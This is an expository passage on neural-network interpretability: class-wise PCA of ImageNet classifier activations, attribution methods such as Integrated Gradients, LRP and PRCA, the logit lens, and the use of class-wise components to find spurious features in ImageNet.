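The class-wise components are perpendicular to each other only in the weighted space. To measure vⱼ from the original activations, we have to multiply its entries by the class weights. In the example, this turns v₁ and v₂ into multiples of (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are 53 degrees apart. So if we call two class-wise components unrelated because they are perpendicular, we are describing their contributions to one class, and the corresponding patterns of neurons can overlap considerably.

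The split is exact for any image, including images of other classes, if we keep all 2,048 directions. The training images of one ImageNet class have no variance along hundreds of these directions, so the software chooses them arbitrarily. A new image can still differ from the sample mean along them. It makes sense to report their contributions as a single remainder, and to report one sum for components with nearly equal eigenvalues. If PCA on another sample rotates two such components within their plane, their separate contributions change, but their sum does not.

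### What a contribution leaves out

The constant **1**ᵀψ̄ contains whatever the images of the class have in common. Suppose that a bird feeder adds 3 to the "hummingbird" logit and that one component captures this effect perfectly. If 10% of the hummingbird photographs show a feeder, the average effect of 0.3 goes into the constant. The component then contributes 2.7 on photographs with a feeder and −0.3 on those without. If 90% of the photographs show one, the contributions are 0.3 and −2.7. If all of them do, the feeder's effect does not vary, so PCA cannot find it and the full 3 goes into the constant. A contribution of zero means that an image is average for its class in this respect, not that it lacks the feature.

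This is also the main difference from an earlier method by Singla and Feizi, which Neuhaus and colleagues compare with their own. Singla and Feizi's method ranks neurons by their average weighted activation over the images that the network assigns to the class. These averages are nearly the same as the entries of ψ̄, so the ranking describes the constant, while the class-wise components describe the variation around it. A neuron that is equally active on every hummingbird photograph could rank first but contribute nothing to any leading component.

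A contribution also refers to the logit of one class, but the network's answer depends on all of them. Add a second class to the example, with weights 1 and 2 and a bias of zero. With only these two classes, the softmax function gives the following probabilities:

| Image | Logit of the original class | Logit of the second class | Difference | Probability of the original class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
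| P | 12 | 15 | −3 | 5% |
| Q | 4 | 5 | −1 | 27% |
| R | 8 | 8.5 | −0.5 | 38% |
| S | 8 | 11.5 | −3.5 | 3% |

Going from Q to P raises the logit of the original class from 4 to 12, entirely because of v₁. The probability of that class still falls from 27% to 5%, because the logit of the second class rises more. The original class has a probability of 38% for R and 3% for S, although neither image has any class-wise contribution. R and S differ in v₂, which strongly affects the choice between the classes but never changes the logit of the original class.

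To explain the choice between two classes, we have to split the difference of their logits. With weights w and w′ and biases b and b′, this is

f(x) − f′(x) = (b − b′) + (w − w′)ᵀμ + ((w − w′)ᵀu₁)s₁ + ((w − w′)ᵀu₂)s₂ + …

For image R, the constant is −2 and the ordinary components add 0.48 and 1.02, for a total of −0.5. These components cancelled in the logit, but here they both favour the original class. The same ordinary PCA can be reused for every pair of classes, whereas the class-wise method would need a new PCA, with w − w′ in place of w, for each of the 499,500 pairs in ImageNet.

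Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, use the same difference of weights to explain the decisions of text classifiers. They project the activation vector onto w − w′ and discard the rest, since any direction perpendicular to w − w′ supports both classes equally. In one experiment, a language model judged whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models for this task often answer "follows" when the two sentences use the same words. Jacovi and colleagues removed the information about shared words from the activations and measured the probability of "follows" as a share of the combined probability of "follows" and one alternative. This share fell by 0.433 when the alternative was "neither" but by only 0.006 when it was "contradicts", so a feature's importance can depend almost entirely on which alternative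 is considered.

With many classes, the target class may have several serious competitors. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated an experiment that tested the effect of competitors on nine ImageNet classifiers. They changed the pixels of photographs very slightly, using different rules to choose the direction of the change. Following the gradient of the target's logit raised that logit. To raise the target's probability and the accuracy, they had to subtract either the gradient of the strongest competitor's logit or a weighted average of the gradients for all the other classes, with each class weighted by its share of the non-target probability.

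The same weighting works for ordinary components. A component's contribution to the target's logit, minus the weighted average of its contributions to the other logits, shows whether moving along the component makes the target more or less probable, for small changes in the score. Eriksson and colleagues tested pixels, not components, but the logits compete in the same way in both cases.

A network's predictions don't fully determine its logits. According to lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh, adding the same vector to the weights of both classes in a two-class model leaves all predictions unchanged. In the example, subtracting (1, 0) from both sets of weights gives (1, 1) and (0, 2). The differences between the logits, and so the probabilities, stay the same. But the weighted vectors of the original class now equal its activation vectors, so class-wise PCA returns the ordinary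 components. For image R, the contributions change from zero for both components to −0.99 and 0.49.

A convention can remove this freedom. The documentation of TransformerLens' *HookedTransformer*, a software tool for studying language models, describes an option that subtracts the average output weights from every token's weights. This changes the logits but not the log probabilities. The same step works for an image classifier, with classes in place of tokens. Weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training, tends to keep the average small anyway, so the step may make little difference in practice, which takes very little computation to check.

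Each class-wise component also belongs to only one class. The second component for "hummingbird" has no counterpart among the components for "bee", and its contribution gives no information about the "bee" logit. With 2,048 components for each of 1,000 classes, there are about two million in total, compared with 2,048 for a single ordinary PCA. This is not a major drawback for someone studying one class, and class-wise components can fit that class more closely, but the shared components of ordinary PCA are more convenient for comparing classes.

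The way a logit splits into contributions depends on the basis, as in the earlier example with turned axes. For image R, the two neurons contribute 1 and −1 relative to their averages, the ordinary components contribute −1.25 and 1.25, and the class-wise components contribute nothing. If the first axis were w itself, scaled to length 1, it would account for the whole logit of every image apart from the constant, and the perpendicular directions would contribute nothing. That split would be accurate but would only restate the logit. Finding out which split corresponds to meaningful parts of the image requires looking at the images with high contributions, or changing a feature and observing the effect.

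### Contribution analysis from 1989 to 1994

In 1989, long before ImageNet classifiers, Sanger proposed analysing activations multiplied by their outgoing weights, a method he called contribution analysis. Shultz and Elman summarise the argument for it in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*. A neuron has little effect through a connection if either its activation or the connection's weight is small, even if the other is large, and the product takes both into account.

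Sanger's definition had a third factor, the sign of the correct output, so a positive contribution pushed the output towards the right answer and a negative one pushed it away. Sanger applied the method to a small version of NETtalk, a network that converts written English into speech sounds. The contributions formed a three-dimensional array, with one entry for each combination of output, hidden neuron and input. Sanger ran PCA on two-dimensional slices of this array, each for a single output or a single hidden neuron.

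A slice for one output is very close to the matrix that Neuhaus and colleagues analyse for one class. They use only images of that class, so the correct output is always positive, and Sanger's third factor would always be 1 and have no effect.

Bullinaria's *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* shows what can go wrong when PCA ignores the outgoing weights. Bullinaria studied a NETtalk-style network with 300 hidden neurons that had learned to pronounce 2,998 one-syllable words perfectly, including exceptions. The first two components of its hidden activations separated vowels, consonants and silent letters, but many exceptions, such as "give", fell in the wrong group even though the network pronounced them correctly. The first three components explained only 9.6%, 7.8% and 6.7% of the variance, so a plot of two or three leaves out most of it. When Bullinaria projected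 the activations onto the network's output weights instead, the long and short "i" sounds separated clearly. This projection necessarily agrees with the network, since it is the output before the final nonlinearity. Bullinaria also notes that using contributions leaves many more numbers to reduce, because each output has its own set.

Shultz and Elman extended the method to networks trained with cascade-correlation, an algorithm that adds hidden neurons one at a time during training, each in its own layer. Every input and hidden neuron connects directly to the output, so analyzing any one layer would miss much of what the network does. Shultz and Elman put the contributions through all these direct connections into one table and ran PCA on it. A hidden neuron can also act through neurons added after it, and this indirect influence is included in the later neurons' contributions.

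Shultz and Oshima-Takane (1994), in *Analysis of unscaled contributions in cross connected networks*, then dropped the sign of the correct output and reported more interesting components. A network has no access to the correct output when it processes an input, so the sign was never part of its computation. Later that year, Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane (1994), in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, stopped standardising the contributions and applied PCA to the covariance matrix instead of the correlation matrix used in the earlier studies.

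Standardising the contributions undoes the scaling by the weights. The standard deviation of a contribution is the standard deviation of the activation times the absolute value of the weight, so dividing by it cancels the weight and leaves only its sign. In the four-image example, the correlation between the two neurons' contributions is 0.6 for any pair of positive weights. PCA on the correlation matrix would therefore give components with 80% and 20% of the variance whether the weights were 2 and 1 or 200 and 1. With the covariance matrix and weights of 200 and 1, the first component would consist almost entirely of the first neuron and explain more than 99.9% of the variance.

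One of the test problems was a continuous version of XOR. The input was a pair of numbers, x and y, between 0.1 and 1, and the correct output was positive if exactly one of them was above 0.55 and negative otherwise. Shultz and colleagues trained three networks on 100 such pairs, and each network added five or six hidden neurons. In the network they describe in detail, three components explained 96.0% of the variance in the contributions. One component, with 44.3%, separated the positive cases from the negative ones. The other two, with 26.1% and 25.6%, followed x and y, which the network had not been trained to output. With the correlation matrix, the components for x and y had come first, and the one separating positive from negative cases had come third.

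Shultz and colleagues applied a varimax rotation after PCA, so these are not strictly principal components. The rotation turns the chosen components within the space they span so that each one depends strongly on only a few contributions. It leaves the total of 96.0% unchanged but affects each component's share. The clear separation between output, x and y may be partly due to the rotation.

The covariance matrix had its greatest advantage on a harder problem, telling apart two interlocking spirals of 97 points each. The networks needed 12 to 16 hidden neurons. In the network described in detail, six components explained 97.9% of the variance. The second and fourth, which explained 20.7% and 9.8%, together separated the spirals except for 11 points on each. The largest explained 40.7% and mainly followed the x coordinate. None of the analyses based on correlation matrices had separated the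 spirals at all.

The separation is to be expected, because the networks had learned every training point, and so adding up each point's contributions tells the spirals apart perfectly. PCA showed how the distinction was spread over the components, and that it was not in the component with the most variance. Standardising changes the relative size of the contributions, so the leading components no longer have to reflect the differences that determine the output. That may be why the earlier analyses did not show the distinction.

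A third problem gave similar results. The network had to decide whether the sum or the product of two integers was greater than, less than or equal to a third integer. One component, which accounted for 51.1% of the variance, separated "greater" from "less", and another, which accounted for 20.2%, separated multiplication from addition. When the correlation matrix was used instead, the largest components mostly followed the inputs.

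The evidence comes from three small networks per problem, and Shultz and colleagues judged the components by whether they showed distinctions that were already known. For each problem, they found essentially the same distinctions in all three networks, even though the networks had different weights and often different numbers of hidden neurons. They also suggested using the components to predict the effect of removing a hidden neuron, but did not try it.

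In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) took up this idea with a sparse autoencoder in place of PCA. They estimated how much each channel in the hidden layers of ResNet50 contributed to the top logit for 50,000 ImageNet photographs, then split these contributions into recurring patterns with the autoencoder. The patterns matched individual classes more closely than patterns found in the activations did, especially in the intermediate layers. The researchers also used PCA to compare class averages, and needed more components to explain 95% of the variance in the contributions than in the activations.

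## Contributions from layers before the last

In the penultimate layer, each component has its own term in the logit. In earlier layers, the components still add up to the activation vector, but their effects no longer add up to the logit because nonlinear steps follow.

### Why the effects stop adding up

Take an earlier layer with two components, and let the rest of the network compute

f = ReLU(s₁ + s₂ − 2)

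from the scores s₁ and s₂. An image with scores of 3 and 1 has a logit of 2. Setting s₁ to zero lowers the logit by 2, and setting s₂ to zero lowers it by 1. These effects add up to 3, but setting both scores to zero lowers the logit by only 2.

The effect of removing one component also depends on the other. If s₂ were 4, removing the same s₁ of 3 would lower the logit by 3. If s₂ were −1, removing s₁ would change nothing, because the ReLU would output zero either way. Several substitutes for the exact contribution exist, and they can give different values.

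### Gradient times score

The gradient of the logit along a component is the rate at which the logit rises when the score increases slightly. Multiplying it by the score gives

Gⱼ = sⱼ × uⱼᵀ∇f

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the layer's neurons. One backward pass through the network is enough for all components. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the same product, applied to a network's inputs, as a first-order estimate of what would happen if the input were set to zero. In the penultimate layer ∇f is the weight vector w, so the product equals the exact contribution.

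In the example both gradients are 1, so the products are 3 and 1. The estimate for the first component is too high because the ReLU reaches zero before s₁ does, which the gradient at the starting point doesn't reflect. The estimate can also be too low. If the rest of the network computes 4 − ReLU(4 − s₁ − s₂), the logit rises with the scores and levels off at 4. An image with scores of 5 and 1 is on the flat part, so both products are zero, but removing the first component lowers the logit from 4 to 1.

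Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, avoid the zero by comparing each neuron with its value on a reference input. Another remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a path from a reference point to the actual one. With zero scores as the reference and a straight path, this gives

Iⱼ = sⱼ × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂sⱼ at αs) dα

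These contributions always add up to the difference between the logit and its value at the reference point. In the first example the ReLU is active on only half of the path, which halves the contributions:

| Measure | Component 1 | Component 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times score | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Removing one component | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

The Shapley value, from game theory, averages the effect of adding a component over all possible orders of adding the components. Here it also gives 1.5 and 0.5. Both methods give values with the correct sum, but neither 1.5 nor 0.5 is the effect of removing a component from this image.

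### Ablation and the choice of a replacement

Ablation measures that effect directly, by replacing a score and running the rest of the network again:

Δⱼ = f(a) − f(a + (c − sⱼ)uⱼ)

Here a is the activation vector and c is the new score. This requires a separate run for every component and image, and the result depends on c.

PCA scores are centred, so c = 0 sets the component to its average over the images used for PCA. Zero ablation usually means setting the projection uⱼᵀa to zero instead, which also deletes the part of the mean that lies along the component. The network may depend on that part even if the variation around it is unimportant. Massive activations, which some language models depend on to work properly, are an extreme case.

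The mean can be an unnatural value too. If a component's scores cluster around −5 and 5, hardly any real input has a score of zero. Fel, Boutin and colleagues also point out in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) that vectors rebuilt from principal components can have negative entries, which a ReLU never outputs. The later layers then receive inputs outside their normal range, and their response may have little to do with the missing information.

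One can instead replace the score with that of another input, chosen at random, and average over many such replacements. Suppose other images have s₁ values of −3, 0 and 3 equally often. In the first example, with s₂ still at 1, these values give logits of 0, 0 and 2. The logit drops by 1.33 on average, compared with 2 when the mean score is used. Each replacement score occurs in practice, though it may be inconsistent with the image's other scores.

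*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) also considers replacements from a neutral counterpart of the same input, such as a hummingbird photograph with the feeder edited out. Such pairs isolate one difference, but someone has to construct them. Optimal ablation uses a constant chosen to do as little damage as possible. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) starts from the mean and adjusts the constant by gradient descent until the model's loss on the task stops improving. The remaining damage is then more likely to come from lost information than from a badly chosen constant.

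None of these choices solves the problem of backups. In the example where the logit levels off at 4, removing either component alone doesn't change the logit of an image with scores of 5 and 5, but removing both reduces it to zero.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time. Each neuron k passes its relevance Rₖ to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they added to its input:

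Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) Rₖ

Here wⱼₖ is the weight from neuron j to neuron k, and the bias counts as one more input. In the first example, the ReLU's inputs are 3, 1 and −2, which sum to 2, and its relevance is also 2. The components therefore get relevances of 3 and 1, and the bias gets −2. The components' relevances equal gradient times score, and the bias's relevance accounts for the discrepancy in the sum. Without biases, the relevances in each layer add up to the logit.

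Other versions of LRP use different rules. One common rule replaces each weight wⱼₖ with wⱼₖ + γ max(wⱼₖ, 0), so that positive connections count for more. LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass, but its results depend on the chosen rules as well as on the network.

### Tests of importance measures

Fel and colleagues compared ways of estimating the importance of concepts, which are directions extracted from a layer's activations. They removed concepts in order of estimated importance and recorded how quickly the class score fell. They also added concepts back and checked whether the estimates predicted the effects of random removals.

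For the penultimate layer, four measures are provably optimal in all of these tests: gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion (which sets one concept to zero at a time), and RISE (which averages the output over random masks). All four rank the concepts by their exact contributions. The gradient alone does not, since it is the same for every image. These guarantees do not extend to earlier layers, where the estimates on ResNet50 were generally less faithful.

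*ConSim* (2025), a method for evaluating concept explanations, uses gradient times input because of the penultimate-layer theorem. Colin and colleagues cite the source of that theorem for applying gradient times input to neurons and learned directions from 43 layers of ResNet50, where it is only an approximation.

Another popular measure, the total Sobol index, multiplies every concept's coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1:

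Sⱼ = E[Var(f | all multipliers except mⱼ)] / Var(f)

This is the average share of the output's variance that remains when only concept j's multiplier mⱼ can vary. It includes the concept's interactions with all the other concepts. *FACE* (2025) uses it instead of an older gradient-based score.

In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built image classifiers in which the concept contributions at any layer add up exactly to the logit. They used B-cos networks, which have no biases and whose layers multiply their input by a matrix that depends on that input. When the researchers deleted concepts in order of these contributions, the logit and the accuracy fell much faster than when they used Sobol indices or plain gradients to set the order, especially in earlier layers. The classifiers lost less than 3% in accuracy compared with ordinary B-cos networks.

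Deleting a concept still changes the matrices that multiply the other concepts, so even these contributions do not exactly equal the effects of removing concepts. The comparison required a special architecture, and the measures may differ less in ResNet50.

### Principal Relevant Component Analysis

All of these measures can be applied after PCA has chosen its directions. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) instead use them to choose the directions, in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*. Their method, Principal Relevant Component Analysis (PRCA), selects directions with high relevance to a class rather than high variance.

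For each input, the method combines the activation vector a with a context vector c, which describes the model's response to small changes in the activations. With LRP, its entries are cⱼ = Rⱼ/aⱼ, or zero for inactive neurons. With gradient times input, c is the gradient of the logit, and with Integrated Gradients it is the average gradient along the path. The relevance of a direction u is then

R = (uᵀa)(uᵀc)

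PRCA chooses d perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix U, to make their total relevance as large as possible on average over images of the class:

maximise E[(Uᵀa)ᵀ(Uᵀc)] subject to UᵀU = I

The solution consists of the eigenvectors with the d largest eigenvalues of the matrix

Σ = E[acᵀ + caᵀ]

The average relevance of each eigenvector is half its eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is negative when its direction counts against the class on average. If we replace c with a, the method becomes PCA without centring.

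For the four images P to S from the previous section, the mean activation is (2, 4), and c in the penultimate layer is always the weight vector (2, 1). Σ therefore has diagonal entries of 8 and off-diagonal entries of 10, and its eigenvalues are 18 and −2. The first PRCA direction, (0.71, 0.71), has an average relevance of 9 and the second has −1, which add up to the average logit of 8. The first direction of uncentred PCA, about (0.43, 0.90), has a lower average relevance than the first PRCA direction, at 7.9.

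This calculation used the mean of the images but not the differences between them. In the penultimate layer, PRCA therefore describes the constant part of the logit, which class-wise neural PCA leaves out. For example, a feeder present in every hummingbird photograph could contribute to the leading PRCA direction. In earlier layers, the context vector varies from image to image, so differences between images can affect the result, but PRCA still maximizes average relevance.

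Chormai and colleagues illustrate the method with a synthetic two-dimensional activation space. They fit one direction with uncentred PCA and one with PRCA, then plot average relevance against the angle of the direction. The PRCA direction lies closer to the model's response and has the highest average relevance. PRCA is designed to maximise average relevance, so this result does not test the method.

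For a real test, they used 50 ImageNet classes and seven classes of scenes from the Places365 collection. For each class they took 10,000 activation vectors from 500 training images and found the leading direction. They then made heatmaps showing which parts of new images were relevant through that direction alone, and removed image patches in order of relevance. If a heatmap identifies what the network uses, the class score should fall quickly. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, so lower is better. VGG16 appears in two separately trained versions:

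| Network and attribution method | Random direction | Most relevant neuron | Uncentred PCA | PRCA | Whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (TorchVision), LRP | 9.28 | 7.67 | 7.92 | 5.36 | 5.97 |
| VGG16 (NetDissect), LRP | 8.22 | 6.81 | 6.45 | 4.91 | 4.98 |
| NFNet-F0, LRP | 5.46 | 4.55 | 6.64 | 3.84 | 3.75 |
| VGG16 (TorchVision), Shapley | 8.82 | 7.30 | 6.07 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| VGG16 (NetDissect), Shapley | 8.06 | 6.93 | 5.85 | 5.56 | 4.98 |
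| ResNet18 on Places365, LRP | 4.81 | 3.98 | 3.89 | 3.80 | 3.60 |

PRCA had the best score of the four single directions every time. Its lead over PCA was large in the first three rows, about the size of the error bars with Shapley values, and well within them on ResNet18. In the first row, PRCA even did better than the whole layer. The researchers think this is because the whole layer also contains evidence against the class, which can hide weakly relevant features.

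PCA beat the most relevant neuron in four of the six rows, even though the PCA direction was chosen without using relevance. In NFNet-F0, however, it did worse than a random direction. Uncentred PCA tends to follow the average activation vector, so neither result is strong evidence about the centred components used elsewhere. The test also measures where in an image the evidence lies, not what the network does without the component.

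PRCA finds one relevant subspace and is not designed to separate the concepts in it. Chormai and colleagues propose a second method to separate them, which divides the activation space into several subspaces and favours those with very high relevance on some images. On a basketball photograph, its four subspaces picked out the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball. In the corresponding patch test on VGG16 (TorchVision) with LRP, this method scored 2.81, and a version that did not use the model's response scored 3.20. On NFNet-F0, both scored 1.96.

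### Decomposing the contributions themselves

Melander and colleagues call their method CODEC, short for contribution decomposition. They measured the contributions of ResNet50's channels using Integrated Gradients with ten steps and added up the results over all image positions.

In the penultimate layer, with a reference of zero and a fixed class, the contributions are the weighted activations that class-wise neural PCA analyses. In earlier layers, they still add up to the change in the logit from the reference input, apart from the error of using only ten steps. PCA on them would therefore split the logit just as class-wise PCA does. CODEC instead uses a sparse autoencoder with three times as many patterns as channels. The autoencoder learns only from the positive contributions, so its patterns leave out evidence against the predicted class.

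The autoencoder reconstructed contributions about as well as activations, with average R² values of 0.85 and 0.84. But contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were at every layer. In early layers, channels that added a lot to the logit at some image positions also tended to subtract a lot at others, but this link weakened with depth.

Melander and colleagues then tested whether they could use the patterns to control the network. They found the pattern most correlated with a class and removed the channels with the largest weights in it. For "black widow", removing about 2% of the channels, chosen from the two best-matching patterns, greatly reduced accuracy on that class but had little effect on other classes. Keeping only the selected channels had the opposite effect. Across classes, patterns of contributions identified the necessary channels more reliably than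 patterns of activations. This is good evidence for analysing contributions, but they removed whole neurons and did not include PCA patterns in the comparison.

Results on a vision transformer were weaker, although contributions again did better than activations. In its later layers, removing channels chosen by their activation patterns hurt other classes more than the target class. Evidently, a channel can be very active on images of a class and still make the model less likely to predict that class.

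Computing the contributions takes the most time. For 50,000 images and 16 layers of ResNet50, Integrated Gradients took 4.1 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 1.3 hours for a version of activation times gradient. For language models, Melander and colleagues have so far measured only the running time.

### Language models and the logit lens

In a language model, the classes are the tokens of its vocabulary, and the logits determine which token is likely to come next. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the shared components of ordinary PCA are the practical choice.

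Just before the output matrix, most current models normalise the activation vector x by dividing it by its typical entry size:

r = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

Here d is the number of neurons. If wₜ is the output weight vector of token t, including the normalisation's own learned weights, the logit is

fₜ = (wₜᵀμ + (wₜᵀu₁)s₁ + (wₜᵀu₂)s₂ + …) / r

Unlike the exact formula for an image classifier, which looks similar, this split is linear only if we hold r fixed, because r depends on the input and on every component. For example, if x = (3, 4), the mean is zero and a token has weights (1, 0), then r is 3.54 and the logit is 0.85, all of it from the first axis. Removing the second axis, whose contribution is zero, reduces r to 2.12 and raises the logit to 1.41.

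All tokens share the same r, so it changes how far apart the logits are but not the tokens' ranking. One can also run PCA on the normalised vectors, which discards their lengths but makes the map to the logits exactly linear.

Earlier layers connect more directly to the output in a transformer than in most networks, because each layer adds its result to a running vector instead of replacing it. The final vector is therefore the vector at an earlier layer plus everything that later layers add. The logit lens skips these additions and applies the final normalisation and the output matrix straight to the earlier vector, which gives the tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. A high score on component j directly promotes the tokens t with the largest wₜᵀuⱼ.

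This is an approximation because the later additions depend on the earlier vector. A component may directly add 1 to a token's logit while a later layer subtracts 1 in response, leaving no net effect. Another component may promote no recognisable tokens because its role is to pass information to a later layer. The earlier vector also has a different r, and the model may represent the same information along different directions at different depths.

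Barez and colleagues discuss the logit lens alongside the tuned lens, which trains a separate transformation for each layer to match the model's final predictions. This makes early layers easier to read, but the transformation can also pick up information that merely correlates with the prediction, so ablation is still needed to test whether the model uses a component.

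## Using class-wise components to find spurious features in ImageNet

Neuhaus and colleagues used class-wise neural PCA to search all 1,000 ImageNet classes for cues that mislead image classifiers.

### Spurious and harmful features

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) distinguishes core features, which are always part of an object, from spurious features, which tend to appear with the object but are not part of it. Fingers, for example, are a spurious feature of the class "Band Aid".

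Neuhaus and colleagues' definition of a spurious feature also depends on the classifier. A bird feeder is correlated with "hummingbird" because many photographs show the two together, although feeders also occur without hummingbirds. The feeder becomes a spurious feature if the classifier uses it as evidence for "hummingbird", and a harmful one if the feeder alone is enough to trigger the class, as it is here. Many spurious features are not harmful in this sense, and people also use context to become more confident about what they see.

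Harmful features can cause two kinds of error. In the first, the classifier assigns a class to images that don't belong to it, such as labeling pictures of empty bird feeders "hummingbird". Test accuracy may not reveal this, because the feeders in ImageNet's own photographs usually appear with hummingbirds. In the second, two classes share a feature that is more common in one of them. Both fireboats and fountains produce jets of water, but more of the training images with jets show fireboats, so the classifier labels many fountains "fireboat". Feeders can also cause the second kind of error, because the classifier labels photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird" even though "bee" is an ImageNet class.

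### Choosing ten components per class

The search starts with an adversarially robust ResNet50. Imperceptible changes to an image's pixels can change an ordinary classifier's answer. Adversarial training exposes a network to such changes so that it learns to resist them, but it also makes the network less accurate. The robust ResNet50 classified 57.4% of ImageNet's test images correctly, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary ResNet50.

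Robustness matters because the method uses synthetic images to show what a component responds to. Neuhaus and colleagues begin with a uniformly grey image g and change its pixels to make the component's contribution αⱼ as large as possible:

z = g + δ, where δ maximises αⱼ(g + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ 30

Every colour value in g is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the limit of 30 allows a typical change of about 0.08 per colour value. In a robust network, the optimisation has to produce recognisable shapes to raise the contribution, whereas meaningless noise would be enough in an ordinary one. For the second component of "hummingbird", it produced a bird feeder without a bird.

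Starting from a grey image ensures that anything visible in the result comes from the network. Singla and Feizi start from a training photograph that already excites the neuron and exaggerate what is there, so their result often resembles the photograph.

The two million class-wise components are too many to inspect. Because the eigenvalues and contributions fall off quickly, Neuhaus and colleagues kept the 128 components with the most variance in each class and made a synthetic image for each component. They then selected the ten in each class whose images got the highest probability for that class. Each image is optimised to raise only its own component's contribution, so a high probability suggests that this pattern alone can trigger the class. A component ranked 100th by variance can therefore be selected over one ranked second.

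### Labelling the components

For each of the ten components, a person saw the synthetic image and the five training photographs of the class with the largest contributions. Each of the six pictures came with a heatmap from GradCAM, a method that uses gradients to highlight the regions that matter most for a chosen score. The score here was the component's contribution. The person marked the component as spurious only if it met three conditions:

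- The synthetic image mainly shows something that does not belong to the class.
- All five photographs show the same thing.
- The heatmaps mostly highlight areas away from the class object.

Labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. The first labeller, a machine learning researcher, marked 337 components. A second person checked these and removed any they disagreed with, which left 322 components in 233 classes. This check could not recover components the first labeller had missed.

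The method can find cues that are not common. The feeder is visible in 15% of the hummingbird training photographs, and another 15% show part of one, which a separate component picks up. The method misses a spurious feature if its component is not among the ten selected, or if people can't recognise the feature in the pictures. Singla and Feizi warn that their own method may miss cues that heatmaps and synthetic images cannot show, such as a person's gender, and this method probably has the same limitation.

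### Checking the features on real photographs

A synthetic image of a bird feeder might fool only the network used to generate it. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore searched OpenImages, a collection of 9 million photographs, for real pictures that show a spurious feature without the class object. They sorted the collection by the component's contribution and checked the top 625 images that the robust network assigned to the class. They kept an image only if three ordinary classifiers also assigned it to the class and the class object was absent.

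In the examples Neuhaus and colleagues describe, this left from 77 images (for "hummingbird") to 179 (for "freight car"). The classifiers labelled walls with graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Ordinary networks make the same mistakes, so Neuhaus and colleagues attribute them more to the training photographs than to the way any one network was trained. The search kept only images that all four classifiers got wrong, so it shows that they share these errors but not how often they make them.

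Many of the pictures found for "hummingbird" showed red flowers instead of feeders. OpenImages contains few pictures of hummingbird feeders, so the researchers had to search Flickr to get enough. The component's synthetic image also has features of red flowers, which parts of real feeders imitate. The component therefore responds to at least two things that people would name separately.

They also used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to edit photographs. The edits increased both a component's contribution and the probability of its class while keeping the picture close to the original. For "freight car", the diffusion model added graffiti but nothing that looked like a freight car, and the robust network's prediction changed to "freight car".

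### Comparison with single neurons

Singla and Feizi had already searched for spurious features using the neurons of a robust ResNet50. For each class, they chose the five neurons with the largest average contribution to the logit. Five crowd workers looked at each neuron's most activating images, with heatmaps and exaggerated versions, and decided whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. The majority vote set the label. In 232 classes, this gave 1,160 combinations of neuron and class, and the workers judged 160 of them to be spurious.

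Neuhaus and colleagues report that Singla and Feizi's neuron-based approach found 630 spurious features in 357 classes across all of ImageNet. That is almost twice their own total of 322, from half as many candidates per class. But the totals are not comparable, because the two groups used different networks and criteria. Singla and Feizi counted any spurious feature that a majority of workers recognised, while Neuhaus and colleagues counted only harmful ones, and required the synthetic image to show the feature without the object and both labellers to agree. The neuron total can also include the same feature several times. For "groom", four of the top five neurons responded to nearly the same photographs, and the workers labelled three of them spurious and one core.

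For a fairer comparison, Neuhaus and colleagues ran class-wise PCA on the robust network that Singla and Feizi had used. They compared the top five components with the top five neurons in every class, representing each by the five training images that activated it most. For each image, they measured the distance to the most similar image from each of the other four components or neurons. This gave 100,000 distances each for components and neurons. On three measures of image similarity, the components' images were generally further apart than the neurons' images. These measures are mainly designed to compare versions of the same picture, so large distances may mean little.

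Counting identical images is simpler. If all five neurons of a class had the same five images, there would be 50 identical pairs. The table lists the three classes with the most identical pairs for each method:

| Method | Class | Identical pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Top five neurons | Badger | 28 |
| Top five neurons | King snake | 24 |
| Top five neurons | Groom | 24 |
| Top five components | Lumbermill | 10 |
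| Top five components | Barbershop | 8 |
| Top five components | English foxhound | 5 |

Three of the five badger neurons had the same five images. Inspecting all three reveals no more than inspecting one, and such duplicates can keep a spurious feature out of the top five. For "hummingbird", the top neurons had similar groups of photographs and did not reveal the feeder, but the components did. For "king snake", one component responded to hands. For "groom", separate components responded to brides, to ceilings with lamps and to trees. Several components for "lumbermill" repeated each other, but they still revealed a spurious feature, tree trunks and planks, that the top five neurons did not.

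Neuhaus and colleagues attribute the greater variety to the right angles between components. But they also ranked neurons by their average contribution and components by variance. Neurons that respond to a typical badger will all have a high average contribution. Ranking the neurons by the variance of their contributions would show how much of the difference is due to the ranking rule. Some duplication would probably remain, since neurons that rise and fall together can all have high variance.

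### The Spurious ImageNet test set

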